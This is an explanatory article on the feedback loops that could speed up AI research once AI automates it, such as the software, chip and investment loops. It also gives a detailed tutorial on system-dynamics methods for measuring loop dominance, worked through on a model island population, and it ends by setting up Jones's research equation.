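# Which feedback loops dominate when AI systems automate AI research

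## The feedback loops in AI research

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems for much of the research that leads to the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and generate training data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI wrote a few percent of the approved code at the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Better AI systems do better research, which can in turn improve the systems. This circular chain of causes is a feedback loop. AI research has several such loops, and other forces hold them back. Researchers can use system dynamics, the study of how stocks, flows and feedback produce behaviour over time, to find out which loop drives progress at a given time.

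### Stocks, flows and links

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is its rate of change. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the tap and drain set its flows. In AI research, the stocks include installed chips, data and staff. The most important stock in this section is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power (or "compute") that developers need to reach a fixed level of AI capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold.

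A causal link is positive if a rise in the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise be, as longer showers raise the water bill. It is negative if a rise in the cause makes the effect lower, as thicker insulation cuts heat loss. A chain of links that returns to its starting point is a loop. A loop with an even number of negative links, or none, is reinforcing, meaning it amplifies a change in any of its variables. A loop with an odd number is balancing, meaning it counteracts the change.

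Population growth is a reinforcing loop, because more people have more children, who later have children of their own. A thermostat creates a balancing loop, because it turns the furnace on when the room cools below the setting and off when the room warms up. Both kinds of loop often affect the same quantity. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a chapter of Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems* (2008), gives the example of the world population in 2007, which grew because there were about 21 births and 9 deaths a year per 1,000 people. If a disease had raised deaths to 30 per 1,000, the population would have shrunk, even though the diagram of causes would have been the same. Loops differ in strength, and system dynamics has formal tests for which one dominates.

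A delay is the time between a cause and its effect. When a shower has a long pipe between mixer and showerhead, someone may turn the tap, feel no change, turn it further and get scalded. Delay tends to produce swings in a balancing loop like this one, and it sets the pace of a reinforcing loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time an improvement takes to travel once around a loop its generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The paper gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The howl of feedback climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, whereas a step in AI research can last months or years.

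Elasticity measures the strength of a single link as the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. For example, if the sides of a square grow by 1 percent, its area grows by about 2 percent, so the elasticity is 2. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along a loop to get the loop's strength, so one very weak link makes the whole loop weak.

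### The loops that speed progress up

The software loop needs no new hardware. Better AI takes on more research tasks and does them faster. This research improves training methods, data and the software around the models, which raises algorithmic efficiency. Developers can then train a more capable model on the chips they already have, or run more copies of the current one. Either option provides more labour for the next round of research.

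The number of copies can be very large, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) estimates that the compute used to train a leading model at the time could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Compute used to run trained models, including those that do research, is called inference compute. The main delay in the loop is training each new model. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that this takes about three months, and notes that changing a finished model takes much less time.

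In the chip-technology loop, better AI does research for companies that develop chips and chipmaking machines, such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. Their designs and processes improve, each chip delivers more computing power, and developers use that power to train and run better AI. This loop is slower because new chips take time to manufacture. A new design can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that, at the growth rates of the mid-2020s, factories would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist.

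The chip-production loop increases the number of chips. Better AI, much of it in robots, helps mine materials and build and run chip plants and power stations. The additional chips let more AI run, and that AI helps build still more plants. A new plant takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to close this loop last, because it requires many kinds of physical work and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

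In the investment loop, a company sells access to a better model, or uses it to raise capital, and spends the money on chips, data and staff, which make the next model better. This loop does not depend on automated research. Chips used for training raise capability directly, even without new algorithms. Chips used for experiments or to run AI researchers act through the software loop, as do newly hired human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same diagram to a firm's revenue and to an economy's output, and think the loop is clearly already at work in firms.

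The division into four loops is only a convenience. Davidson and colleagues count three because they leave out investment, and they call their choice "somewhat arbitrary". The software loop, for instance, could be split into a slow part that involves training new models and a fast part that involves changing existing ones. The loops also share links. As Davidson and colleagues point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the chip-technology and chip-production loops would both weaken if extra compute stopped making AI more capable. The investment loop would also weaken considerably, since a large part of the money goes to chips.

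### The forces that hold progress back

Some obstacles to AI progress are balancing loops, in which progress has effects that work against further progress. Others are fixed inputs, which weaken a link in a reinforcing loop, or delays, which slow the loop down.

Diminishing returns to research form a balancing loop. As algorithmic efficiency rises, researchers use up the easy ideas and each further gain takes more work, so efficiency rises more slowly. Economists call this the fishing-out effect. A larger stock of past discoveries also gives researchers more to build on, which creates a reinforcing loop between the same two quantities. A model that records only the net effect can therefore show one weak loop instead of two opposing ones. Ord describes a related effect, "stepping on toes", in which twice as many researchers working at the same time get less than twice as much done because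 they duplicate each other's work. This lowers the elasticity of the link from research labour to improvements, but it does not form a loop.

Experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, is a fixed input to the software loop. Software research does not change the number of chips, so it creates no opposing feedback through compute. Scarce compute instead weakens the link between research effort and progress. If AI researchers need experiments to make progress, doubling their number without adding compute would speed up progress only a little.

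Progress could, however, turn this scarcity into a balancing loop. Better methods lead to larger models, and tests relevant to larger models may need more compute, so the same chips allow fewer tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion of progress if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments must grow this way. Rising chip prices can also create a balancing loop that counteracts the investment loop. If the whole industry spends more on chips and supply does not keep up, each dollar buys fewer chips.

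Training data also comes mostly from outside the feedback loops. People write text at their own pace, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly worked around this by having models generate attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that pass a check. Better AI then produces better training data, which makes data part of the software loop. In biology, the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, so data remains more of a constraint.

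Tasks that only humans can do weaken the software loop much as scarce compute does. Suppose research is a series of steps, and the human steps take up a tenth of the time. If AI made all the other steps instantaneous, research would still go only ten times faster. The constraint loosens each time AI masters one of the remaining tasks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which AI speeds up the part of the work it does well until nearly all the remaining effort goes into the rest.

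Construction delays lengthen the generation time of the chip-production loop but do not reverse the sign of any link. A plant that takes four years to build eventually adds as many chips as one that takes two. Long training runs have the same effect on the software loop.

### Three kinds of growth

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a reinforcing loop "supplies no growth law by itself". The outcome depends on what happens to the growth rate, which is the increase in each period as a share of the current level. As the quantity rises, this rate falls in sub-exponential growth, stays constant in exponential growth, and rises in faster-than-exponential growth. The table shows an invented index of algorithmic efficiency in each case.

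| Kind of growth | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-exponential (adds 1 each period) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | falls from 100% to 20% |
| Exponential (doubles each period) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | stays at 100% |
| Faster than exponential (multiplies by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | rises from 100% to 500% |

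The rows are identical after one period. Similarly, a short run of real data may not be enough to tell which kind of growth is under way.

In Forethought's toy model, the same software loop can slow down, keep a steady pace or accelerate, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. One AI researcher, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes twice as many, every doubling takes 2 months. If each takes one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in month eight. Economists summarise the balance between growing research capacity and harder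 ideas with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Progress in the toy model accelerates when r is above 1.

Human population has actually grown faster than exponentially. By the figures in Davidson and colleagues' note on acceleration, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. They add that such acceleration is always one part of an S-shaped curve, because growth eventually reaches some limit. Even without a limit, faster-than-exponential growth does not have to approach infinity at a fixed date, as it does in many models of AI progress. Ord shows that a loop cannot do this if its generation time has a minimum, however large the gain from each lap. The last row of the table is an example, since it outgrows every exponential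 but is finite in every period.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

The best-known argument about these loops comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

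Good's inference assumes, without saying so, that the feedback outweighs diminishing returns. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructs the argument and identifies this as its most crucial assumption. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis may be false. For example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence might yield a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine would still design a better one, without end, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent.

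According to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, it is very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in computer chess, and the burden of proof is on those who expect an intelligence explosion. In favour of the explosion argument, Chalmers observes that its thesis need not hold for ever, because a limited number of generations could be enough to leave human intelligence far behind. Neither the chess analogy nor Good's reasoning settles the question, which depends on how quickly AI research in particular gets harder.

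Good combined three ideas that later writers separate. The first is AI's ability to do all AI research at the same cost as humans. The second is full automation, in which AI actually does all of the work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the two because companies or regulators may keep people in the process even when AI could replace them. The third is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of AI progress rises without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Full automation does not guarantee this acceleration, as the fizzle in the toy model shows. The acceleration could also begin before full automation, while people still do part of the research, if the feedback loop were strong enough.

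"Intelligence explosion" has no agreed definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances compressed into months or less. The second definition is more useful for describing real events, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Under the second definition, an explosion also doesn't require continued acceleration. If AI replaced human researchers and made progress ten times faster, years of advances would arrive in months even if the pace then held steady.

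Software progress can be fast at first even if it eventually fizzles out. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 35 percent longer, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to leading systems' yearly gain in 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

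## How system dynamics measures loop dominance

When a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop act on the same stock, the stock's path shows only their combined effect. Growth that speeds up and later levels off suggests that the reinforcing loop was stronger at first and the balancing loop afterwards. To confirm this, an analyst needs a definition of "stronger" and a procedure for applying it. Modellers long relied on experience instead. Ford (1999) complained in *A Behavioral Approach to Feedback Loop Dominance Analysis* that the validity of most analyses depended on the modeller's authority, the plausibility of the explanation or "the persuasiveness of the presenter".

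Researchers have developed several formal methods for measuring loop dominance since the early 1980s. All of them analyse a model, meaning a set of equations that a computer solves step by step over time. They differ mainly in how they define a loop's contribution.

### A population with two loops

In a simple example, P animals live on an island. Births each year equal 10 percent of the population, or 0.1P. Deaths from crowding rise with the square of the population and equal 0.0001P² a year. Births form a reinforcing loop, while deaths form a balancing loop because more animals lead to more deaths, which reduce the population. At 1,000 animals there are 100 births and 100 deaths a year, so growth stops. Ecologists call this level the carrying capacity and the S-shaped path towards it logistic growth. Starting from 10 animals, the population takes about 46 years to reach 500.

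| Animals | Births a year | Deaths a year | Net growth a year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9% |
| 300 | 30 | 9 | 21 | 7% |
| 500 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 5% |
| 700 | 70 | 49 | 21 | 3% |
| 900 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 1% |

Births exceed deaths in every row, but net growth starts to fall at 500 animals. The curve bends there because of how the flows change as the population grows, not because of their size. Judging dominance by the larger flow would miss the bend, because the reinforcing loop would then dominate all the way to the carrying capacity.

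### Dominant polarity

One extra animal always adds 0.1 births a year. It also adds about 0.02 deaths a year when there are 100 animals, 0.1 when there are 500 and 0.18 when there are 900. An extra animal therefore raises net growth by about 0.08 a year when there are 100 and lowers it by about 0.08 when there are 900. When there are P animals, an extra one changes net growth by 0.1 − 0.0002P, which is zero at 500.

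Richardson (1995), in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, defines the dominant polarity of a system with one stock as the sign of the change in net flow when the stock rises slightly. Reinforcing loops dominate when the sign is positive, and balancing loops dominate when it is negative. Loop dominance shifts when the sign changes, which in logistic growth happens at half the carrying capacity.

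The growth rate can fall even while a reinforcing loop dominates. Between 100 and 500 animals, the reinforcing loop dominates and the yearly increase rises from 9 to 25 animals. But the growth rate falls from 9 to 5 percent, so growth is sub-exponential throughout. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires more than a dominant reinforcing loop.

Richardson's definition also explains why some reinforcing loops never produce runaway growth. In a simple model of a national economy, people spend part of their income, and their spending becomes other people's income. This reinforcing loop acts on average income alongside a balancing loop, which pulls the average towards current income. The dominant polarity is negative as long as people spend only part of any extra income. More government spending then raises income to a new level, where it settles.

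Dominance can also pass from a balancing loop to a reinforcing one. In Jay Forrester's *World Dynamics* model of 1971, heavy pollution slows the natural absorption of pollution. Richardson calculates that the balancing loop dominates while the model's pollution ratio is below 10, and that neither loop dominates between 10 and 20. Above 20, the reinforcing loop dominates, and pollution can run away even if new emissions stay constant or decline.

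The definition misses a shift in dominance from one balancing loop to another, because the sign stays negative. It also works poorly for systems with several stocks. For predators and their prey, Richardson can calculate a dominant polarity for each population separately, which shows when births or deaths dominate within it. But this leaves out the loop that joins the two populations and causes their cycles.

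### Switching a loop off

Ford's test uses only simulation runs, so it works on models with any number of stocks. He classifies a variable's behaviour by the size of its net rate of change, which stays constant in the linear pattern, rises in the exponential pattern and falls in the logarithmic pattern. "Exponential" here covers any path on which that rate keeps growing in size, including the first half of logistic growth.

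In Ford's definition, a loop dominates a variable when it determines which pattern the variable follows. The analyst picks a variable and a period in which it follows only one pattern. The analyst then switches off one loop and runs the model again. If the pattern changes, that loop dominates the variable in that period. The analyst restores the loop and repeats the test for the other loops and periods.

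One way to switch off a loop in the island model is to hold its flow constant. At 300 animals, growth is speeding up. It still speeds up if deaths are held at 9 a year, but slows down if births are held at 30, so the reinforcing loop dominates and the balancing loop does not. At 700 animals, growth is slowing down. It speeds up if deaths are held at 49 but still slows down if births are held at 70, so the balancing loop now dominates.

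More than one loop can pass the test at once. Ford's example is a building project in which workers can start only a tenth of the tasks at first, and each finished task makes another available. One loop speeds work up by releasing tasks, and another slows it down as fewer available tasks remain. Work proceeds at a constant rate for the first 27 days. During the first seven, switching off either loop changes this linear pattern, so both dominate. The release loop then dominates alone until day 27, and the slowing loop dominates after that.

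Ford acknowledges that there may be several ways to switch off a loop and that they can give different results. Sato (2017), in *Dominance Analysis Using Pathway Force Decomposition*, prefers holding an influence constant to removing it. Removal tests both whether the influence exists and whether its changes matter, and it can leave an equation that no longer makes sense. Both approaches lead to the same conclusion in the island model, but removing births at 700 animals would change the system much more drastically, turning a gain of 21 animals a year into a loss of 49.

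### Pathway participation and loop impact

Ford's test gives a yes or no for each loop. Pathway methods also measure how much each loop contributes to the curvature of a stock's path, which is the rate at which its net flow changes. In the island model,

curvature = (0.1 − 0.0002P) × net growth.

The first term in the brackets comes from the births loop and the second from the deaths loop. Hayward and Boswell (2014), in *Model behaviour and the concept of loop impact*, call each term the impact of its loop. The impact of the births loop is 0.1 per year at any population. The impact of the deaths loop is −0.02 per year at 100 animals, −0.1 at 500 and −0.18 at 900.

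For loops that pass through several stocks, the speed of each stock also matters. If f is the net flow into stock x, the impact of another stock y on x is

impact (y → x) = (∂f/∂y) × (rate of change of y ÷ rate of change of x).

Here ∂f/∂y is how much the flow changes for a small change in y, with everything else fixed. If y is barely changing, it has little impact even on a flow that is very sensitive to it. Hayward (2020) explains in *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure* that a loop has a separate impact on each of its stocks. The product of these impacts is the loop's gain, which is how much a small change is amplified as it travels once around the loop.

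Loop impact is a simpler form of Mohammad Mojtahedzadeh's pathway participation metric, which dates from the 1990s. Schoenberg's doctoral thesis, *Loops that Matter* (2020), describes how software applies the metric. The software divides the history of one stock into phases in which neither the slope nor the curvature changes sign. It then makes tiny changes to the other stocks that influence this one and measures each causal path's effect on the stock's net flow. The dominant path has the largest effect in the same direction as the stock's change. The metric gives each path's contribution as a share of the total. On the island, the births loop's share falls from 83 percent at 100 animals to 50 percent at 500 and 36 percent at 900.

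The methods can give different results when there is a third loop. Suppose that 2 percent of the animals also die of old age each year, and that crowding deaths are a fifth lower, which keeps the carrying capacity at 1,000. The impacts are now 0.1 for births, −0.02 for old age and −0.00016P for crowding. Growth still begins to slow at 500 animals. Between 500 and 625 animals, neither kind of death outweighs births by itself, but the two together do. Above 625, crowding outweighs births by itself.

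Hayward and Boswell's method selects the smallest group of loops that outweighs the opposing loops. Births therefore dominate first, then the two death loops together, then crowding alone. *Model Behavior and the Strengths of Causal Loops* (Hayward, 2012) found the same sequence in a similar model of limited growth. The pathway participation metric selects the largest single contributor, so crowding dominates from 500 animals onwards. Under Ford's test, old age and crowding each dominate between 500 and 625 animals, because switching off either one makes growth speed up again.

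Sato explains such differences by distinguishing necessary loops from sufficient ones. A loop is necessary if the pattern changes without it, and Ford's method tests for this. A loop is sufficient if it outweighs all opposing loops by itself. In one of Sato's examples, loops of strength 3, 3 and 1 oppose one of strength 5. The two loops of strength 3 are each necessary but not sufficient. If their strengths rise to 6, each is sufficient but not necessary, so switching off one loop at a time reveals no dominant loop. Sato proposes calling a group of loops dominant only if the group is both necessary and sufficient.

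### Eigenvalue elasticity

Eigenvalue elasticity analysis measures how strengthening or weakening a loop would change a system's growth, decay and oscillation. The analyst first linearises the model, replacing each curved relationship with a straight line that matches it near the current state. A linear system's behaviour is a sum of simple patterns, or modes, which grow, decay or oscillate. Each mode has an eigenvalue, a number that sets its rate of growth or decay and the frequency of any oscillation. The analyst then calculates the elasticity of each eigenvalue to the gain, or strength, of each loop.

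The island model has one stock, so it has one eigenvalue, 0.1 − 0.0002P. At 100 animals the eigenvalue is 0.08, so small deviations from the population's path grow by about 8 percent a year. Strengthening the births loop by 1 percent raises the eigenvalue by 1.25 percent, while strengthening the deaths loop by 1 percent lowers it by 0.25 percent. At 900 animals the eigenvalue is −0.08, so small deviations shrink. Strengthening the births loop by 1 percent now slows the decay by 1.25 percent, while strengthening the deaths loop by 1 percent speeds it up by 2.25 percent. At 500 animals the eigenvalue is zero, so the elasticity is undefined, but strengthening either loop by 1 percent changes the eigenvalue by the same absolute amount, in opposite directions.

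Schoenberg, who developed a competing method, considers eigenvalue methods the most comprehensive. They show behaviour that a model could produce from other starting points, and they help find where an intervention would change the system most. However, the mathematics is difficult, and the existing software requires smooth equations. To analyse his model of service quality, Rogelio Oliva had to remove a stock that never changed and replace minimum, maximum and if-then functions with smooth approximations. These changes noticeably altered the model's results.

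### Loops that Matter

Loops that Matter gives each loop one score for the whole system, using values from an ordinary simulation. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, introduced the method. It begins with a link score for each causal link in the model. For a link from x to z, where z is not a stock, the formula is

link score (x → z) = |Δₓz ÷ Δz| × sign(Δₓz ÷ Δx).

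Here Δx and Δz are the actual changes in x and z over one time step, and Δₓz is how much z would have changed if only x had changed. The first part of the formula gives the size of the contribution, and the second gives its direction. If x or z does not change, the score is zero. Suppose z = 2x + y, and x rises from 5 to 7 while y rises from 4 to 5. Then z rises from 14 to 19. The change in x accounts for 4 of those 5 units, so the link from x scores 4/5 and the link from y scores 1/5.

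Links from flows to stocks originally had a separate formula. For an inflow i and an outflow o, it was

link score (inflow → stock) = |i ÷ (i − o)|

link score (outflow → stock) = −|o ÷ (i − o)|.

The other two measures follow from the link scores:

loop score = the product of all link scores around the loop

relative loop score = loop score ÷ the sum of the absolute loop scores of all loops in the set.

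Reinforcing loops have positive scores and balancing loops have negative ones. A loop, or group of loops, dominates if it accounts for at least 50 percent of the change across all stocks in the chosen period. The comparison covers only stocks that feedback loops connect to one another.

Relative scores are necessary because raw scores can become very large when opposing loops almost cancel. Schoenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a new product that spreads by word of mouth through a market of a million people. Just before sales peak, the reinforcing loop scores 9,806 and the balancing loop −9,358, which gives relative scores of 51 and −49 percent. One time step later the relative scores are 49 and −51 percent, so dominance has shifted to the balancing loop as growth starts to slow.

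The commercial modelling program Stella has included the method since version 2.0, according to *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (Schoenberg and Eberlein, 2020). Schoenberg and Eberlein both work for isee systems, which makes Stella.

### The 2023 revision

The original formula fails on the island model. At 700 animals there are 70 births and 49 deaths a year, a net growth of 21. The births loop scores 70/21, or 3.33, and the deaths loop −49/21, or −2.33. Their relative scores are 59 and −41 percent, so the reinforcing births loop still appears to dominate although growth is slowing. Because births exceed deaths until the population reaches the carrying capacity, the formula never shows a shift in dominance.

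If the modeller first combines births and deaths into a single net flow, the relative scores at 700 animals become 42 and −58 percent. Births and deaths are then ordinary inputs to that flow, so the general link formula measures their changes instead of their sizes. The population follows the same path in both versions, so which loop appears to dominate depends on whether the modeller combines the flows.

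Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein (2023), in *Improving Loops that Matter*, identified this flaw and replaced the formula for links from flows to stocks with

link score (inflow → stock) = |Δi ÷ Δ(net flow)|

link score (outflow → stock) = −|Δo ÷ Δ(net flow)|.

In one example, an inflow rises from 5 to 10 and an outflow from 4 to 5, so the net flow rises from 1 to 5. The original formula divides the latest flows by the latest net flow, which gives links of size 2 and 1. The revised formula divides the changes in the flows, 5 and 1, by the change in the net flow, 4, which gives links of size 5/4 and 1/4, the same as if the modeller had combined the flows. In models with one stock, the revised relative scores have the same sizes as the shares in the pathway participation metric.

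### Where the methods agree

On the island, dominance shifts from the births loop to the deaths loop at 500 animals under Richardson's definition, Ford's test, pathway participation, loop impact, eigenvalue analysis and the revised Loops that Matter. Sato compared four of these methods on logistic growth below the carrying capacity and also found they agreed.

This agreement is weaker evidence than six independent confirmations would be, because with a single stock and two opposing loops, all six methods effectively compare the same two terms, 0.1 and 0.0002P. It does show that the methods are consistent with one another.

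The methods' results differ more for models with several stocks. In one well-known model, yeast cells multiply, produce alcohol and then die from it. Schoenberg and colleagues compared their original Loops that Matter method with earlier analyses of this model. In all of them, the births loop dominates first, followed by the loop in which alcohol slows births, and natural deaths dominate at the end. The results differed for the third phase, just before natural deaths take over. Loops that Matter and pathway participation attributed it only to the loop in which alcohol kills cells. An application of Ford's test added the slowing of births, whereas eigenvalue analysis added natural deaths.

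Oscillations are harder to attribute to particular loops because the dominant loop can change within every swing. In the 2023 revision, Schoenberg and colleagues analysed two stocks whose swings gradually shrink. On average, a balancing loop through both stocks has a 44 percent share, a balancing loop on the first stock has 32 percent, and a reinforcing loop on the second has 24 percent. Whenever one stock reaches a turning point, all loops through it briefly score zero, and the loop on the other stock accounts for nearly 100 percent. If the modeller strengthens the reinforcing loop until both single-stock loops average 28 percent, the swings stay the same size. Strengthening it further makes them grow. The averages therefore help explain the behaviour even though no loop averages 50 percent or more.

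A single score per loop makes a large system easier to describe, but the score is less closely tied to any particular stock. In *The Concept of Average Loop Impact*, Hayward argues that a full description needs as many measures for a loop as the loop has stocks. In *A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods*, Hayward and Roach (2024) show that the Loops that Matter pattern for a two-stock system no longer explains the curvature of either stock. Loop impact is therefore better suited to explaining one variable, while Loops that Matter is better suited to comparing loops across a system.

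### Limits of the methods

Results still depend on how the modeller writes the equations. Net growth on the island can be written as 0.1P − 0.0001P² or, equivalently, as 0.1P × (1 − P/1,000). In the second version, the balancing loop shrinks the factor in brackets instead of adding deaths. The impacts become 0.1 × (1 − P/1,000) for the reinforcing loop and −0.1 × P/1,000 for the balancing loop. The table gives the reinforcing loop's share in each version.

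| Animals | Separate births and deaths, original Loops that Matter | Separate births and deaths, revised Loops that Matter | Product version, revised Loops that Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 83% | 90% |
| 300 | 77% | 63% | 70% |
| 500 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 700 | 59% | 42% | 30% |
| 900 | 53% | 36% | 10% |

The revision makes the shift occur at 500 animals in both versions, but the shares still differ. Sato found that above the carrying capacity, even which loop dominates can depend on the version of the equation. At 1,200 animals, the deaths loop dominates when births and deaths are separate. In the product version, the factor in brackets is negative, so the loop that normally produces growth also acts as a balancing loop. Either loop alone would explain the pattern, and neither dominates by itself.

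The developers have partly answered this objection. Schoenberg and colleagues proved in their original paper that splitting a calculation into several steps leaves the loop scores unchanged, as long as the intermediate values change. The problem with separate flows showed that rewriting a model could change the ranking of its loops, which they had thought unlikely, and the revision fixed that case. The 2023 paper treats some of the remaining differences as useful information. It compares two models with identical population paths, whose loop shares differ because crowding raises deaths in one and reduces births in the other. Sato similarly argues that the equations should match the real process. A modeller therefore needs evidence about how crowding works, which the population curve alone cannot provide.

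Relative scores also depend on which loops are listed. Each score is divided by the total for all listed loops, so omitting one raises the shares of the others. Listing every loop is often impractical, since ten stocks with direct links between every pair form more than a million loops. Eigenvalue analyses usually rely on a smaller set of short loops that together cover the model's feedback structure. Schoenberg's thesis describes a model that grows exponentially because of one reinforcing loop, but the standard set for that model contains only balancing loops. The set is chosen before the simulation runs, so it cannot reflect which loops turn out to be strong.

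Schoenberg and Eberlein's solution is to search for the strongest loops at each moment of the simulation. The search is heuristic, so it may miss some strong loops, and the loops it finds can change when the modeller changes a parameter. This makes it difficult to follow one loop across many runs, so they added a function to Stella that reports the score of any loop the modeller specifies.

Loops that Matter gives every loop a score of zero when a system is at rest. When the island has exactly 1,000 animals, for example, the 100 births and 100 deaths a year cancel, so the population does not change. Both loops are still active, as a sudden loss of 100 animals would show. Schoenberg and colleagues suggest that modellers add such a disturbance themselves. They rejected small automatic disturbances because some models use whole numbers as codes, such as for a product's colour, and a value of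 2.1 would be meaningless. Eigenvalue analysis still works on a system at rest if the model is close to linear, because it measures how the system would respond to a disturbance.

Loops that Matter also leaves out influences from outside the loops. This is a serious gap when these influences drive most of the behaviour, as they would in a model of AI research with steadily rising outside funding. For such cases, the method's developers recommend the loop impact method, which measures outside influences as well as loops.

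A loop can have a high score even when the system is changing slowly. A population with a single reinforcing loop has a loop score of 1 whether it grows by 1 or 10 percent a year. Relative scores also look the same in a period of upheaval and in one when almost nothing happens. *Measuring the change in behavior of a system with a single metric* (Schoenberg, Eberlein and Davidsen, 2024) therefore adds a measure of "system change". It compares the amount of change at each moment with the change over the whole simulation, which helps analysts focus on the periods that matter.

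Finally, all of these methods analyze a model, so their scores will be precise but misleading if the model omits an important loop or gives one the wrong strength. *An Open-Source Python Replication of the Loop Impact Method* (2026) checks a new version of Hayward and Boswell's algorithm against the four models in their original paper. This confirms that other researchers can repeat the analysis, but establishing whether the models have the right loops requires evidence about real yeast, epidemics or markets.

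## A loop-dominance calculation for automated AI research

Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no published study that applies these methods to a model of automated AI research, although they may have missed one. The closest work, by Cunningham and colleagues, calculates the strength of each loop from elasticities and compares the total with a threshold, but does not use the dominance tests from system dynamics. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the gain around the loop with the growing difficulty of research. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses system dynamics, but its model of competition between nations is qualitative and sketches the expected S-shaped growth of resources such as skilled labour, water and electricity.

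The calculation below is therefore original. It applies the tests from the previous section to an equation that many economic models of AI research share.

### Jones's research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, in a theory of economic growth in which new ideas become harder to find. For AI research it reads

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

The stock A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is its net flow. L is the quantity of research labour. The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher, which affects the speed of progress but not whether it accelerates.

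The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour. It is above 0 and at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5.

The exponent β (beta) is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed research staff would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. Suppose β is 0.8 and efficiency doubles. The same staff's yearly gain is 15 percent larger in absolute terms, but the base is twice as large, so the growth rate falls by 43 percent.

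With a fixed staff, any positive β makes growth sub-exponential. As Ord summarises it, Jones explained technology's past exponential growth by arguing that better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, which supplied ever more researchers. When labour grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, a research workforce that grows by 8 percent a year sustains efficiency growth of about 5 percent a year.

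The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. To see why, one can add up progress over time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, integrates the equation to get

A^β = A₀^β + βδ × (the sum of L^λ over time),

where A₀ is the starting level of efficiency. Once A is far above A₀, the starting level hardly matters. Doubling the staff throughout the period then multiplies the sum by 2^λ and efficiency by 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings. This assumes that the extra research comes from more people working in parallel. If the same staff worked for twice as long instead, duplication would not increase, and efficiency would double 1/β times.

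### When AI supplies the labour

Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. Economic models usually write this as

L = C·A,

where C is the compute that runs AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same compute supplies twice as much labour. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

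The λ in the exponent of A represents the software loop. According to Ord, Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 had already made the same substitution in models where AI researchers speed up improvements in computer hardware.

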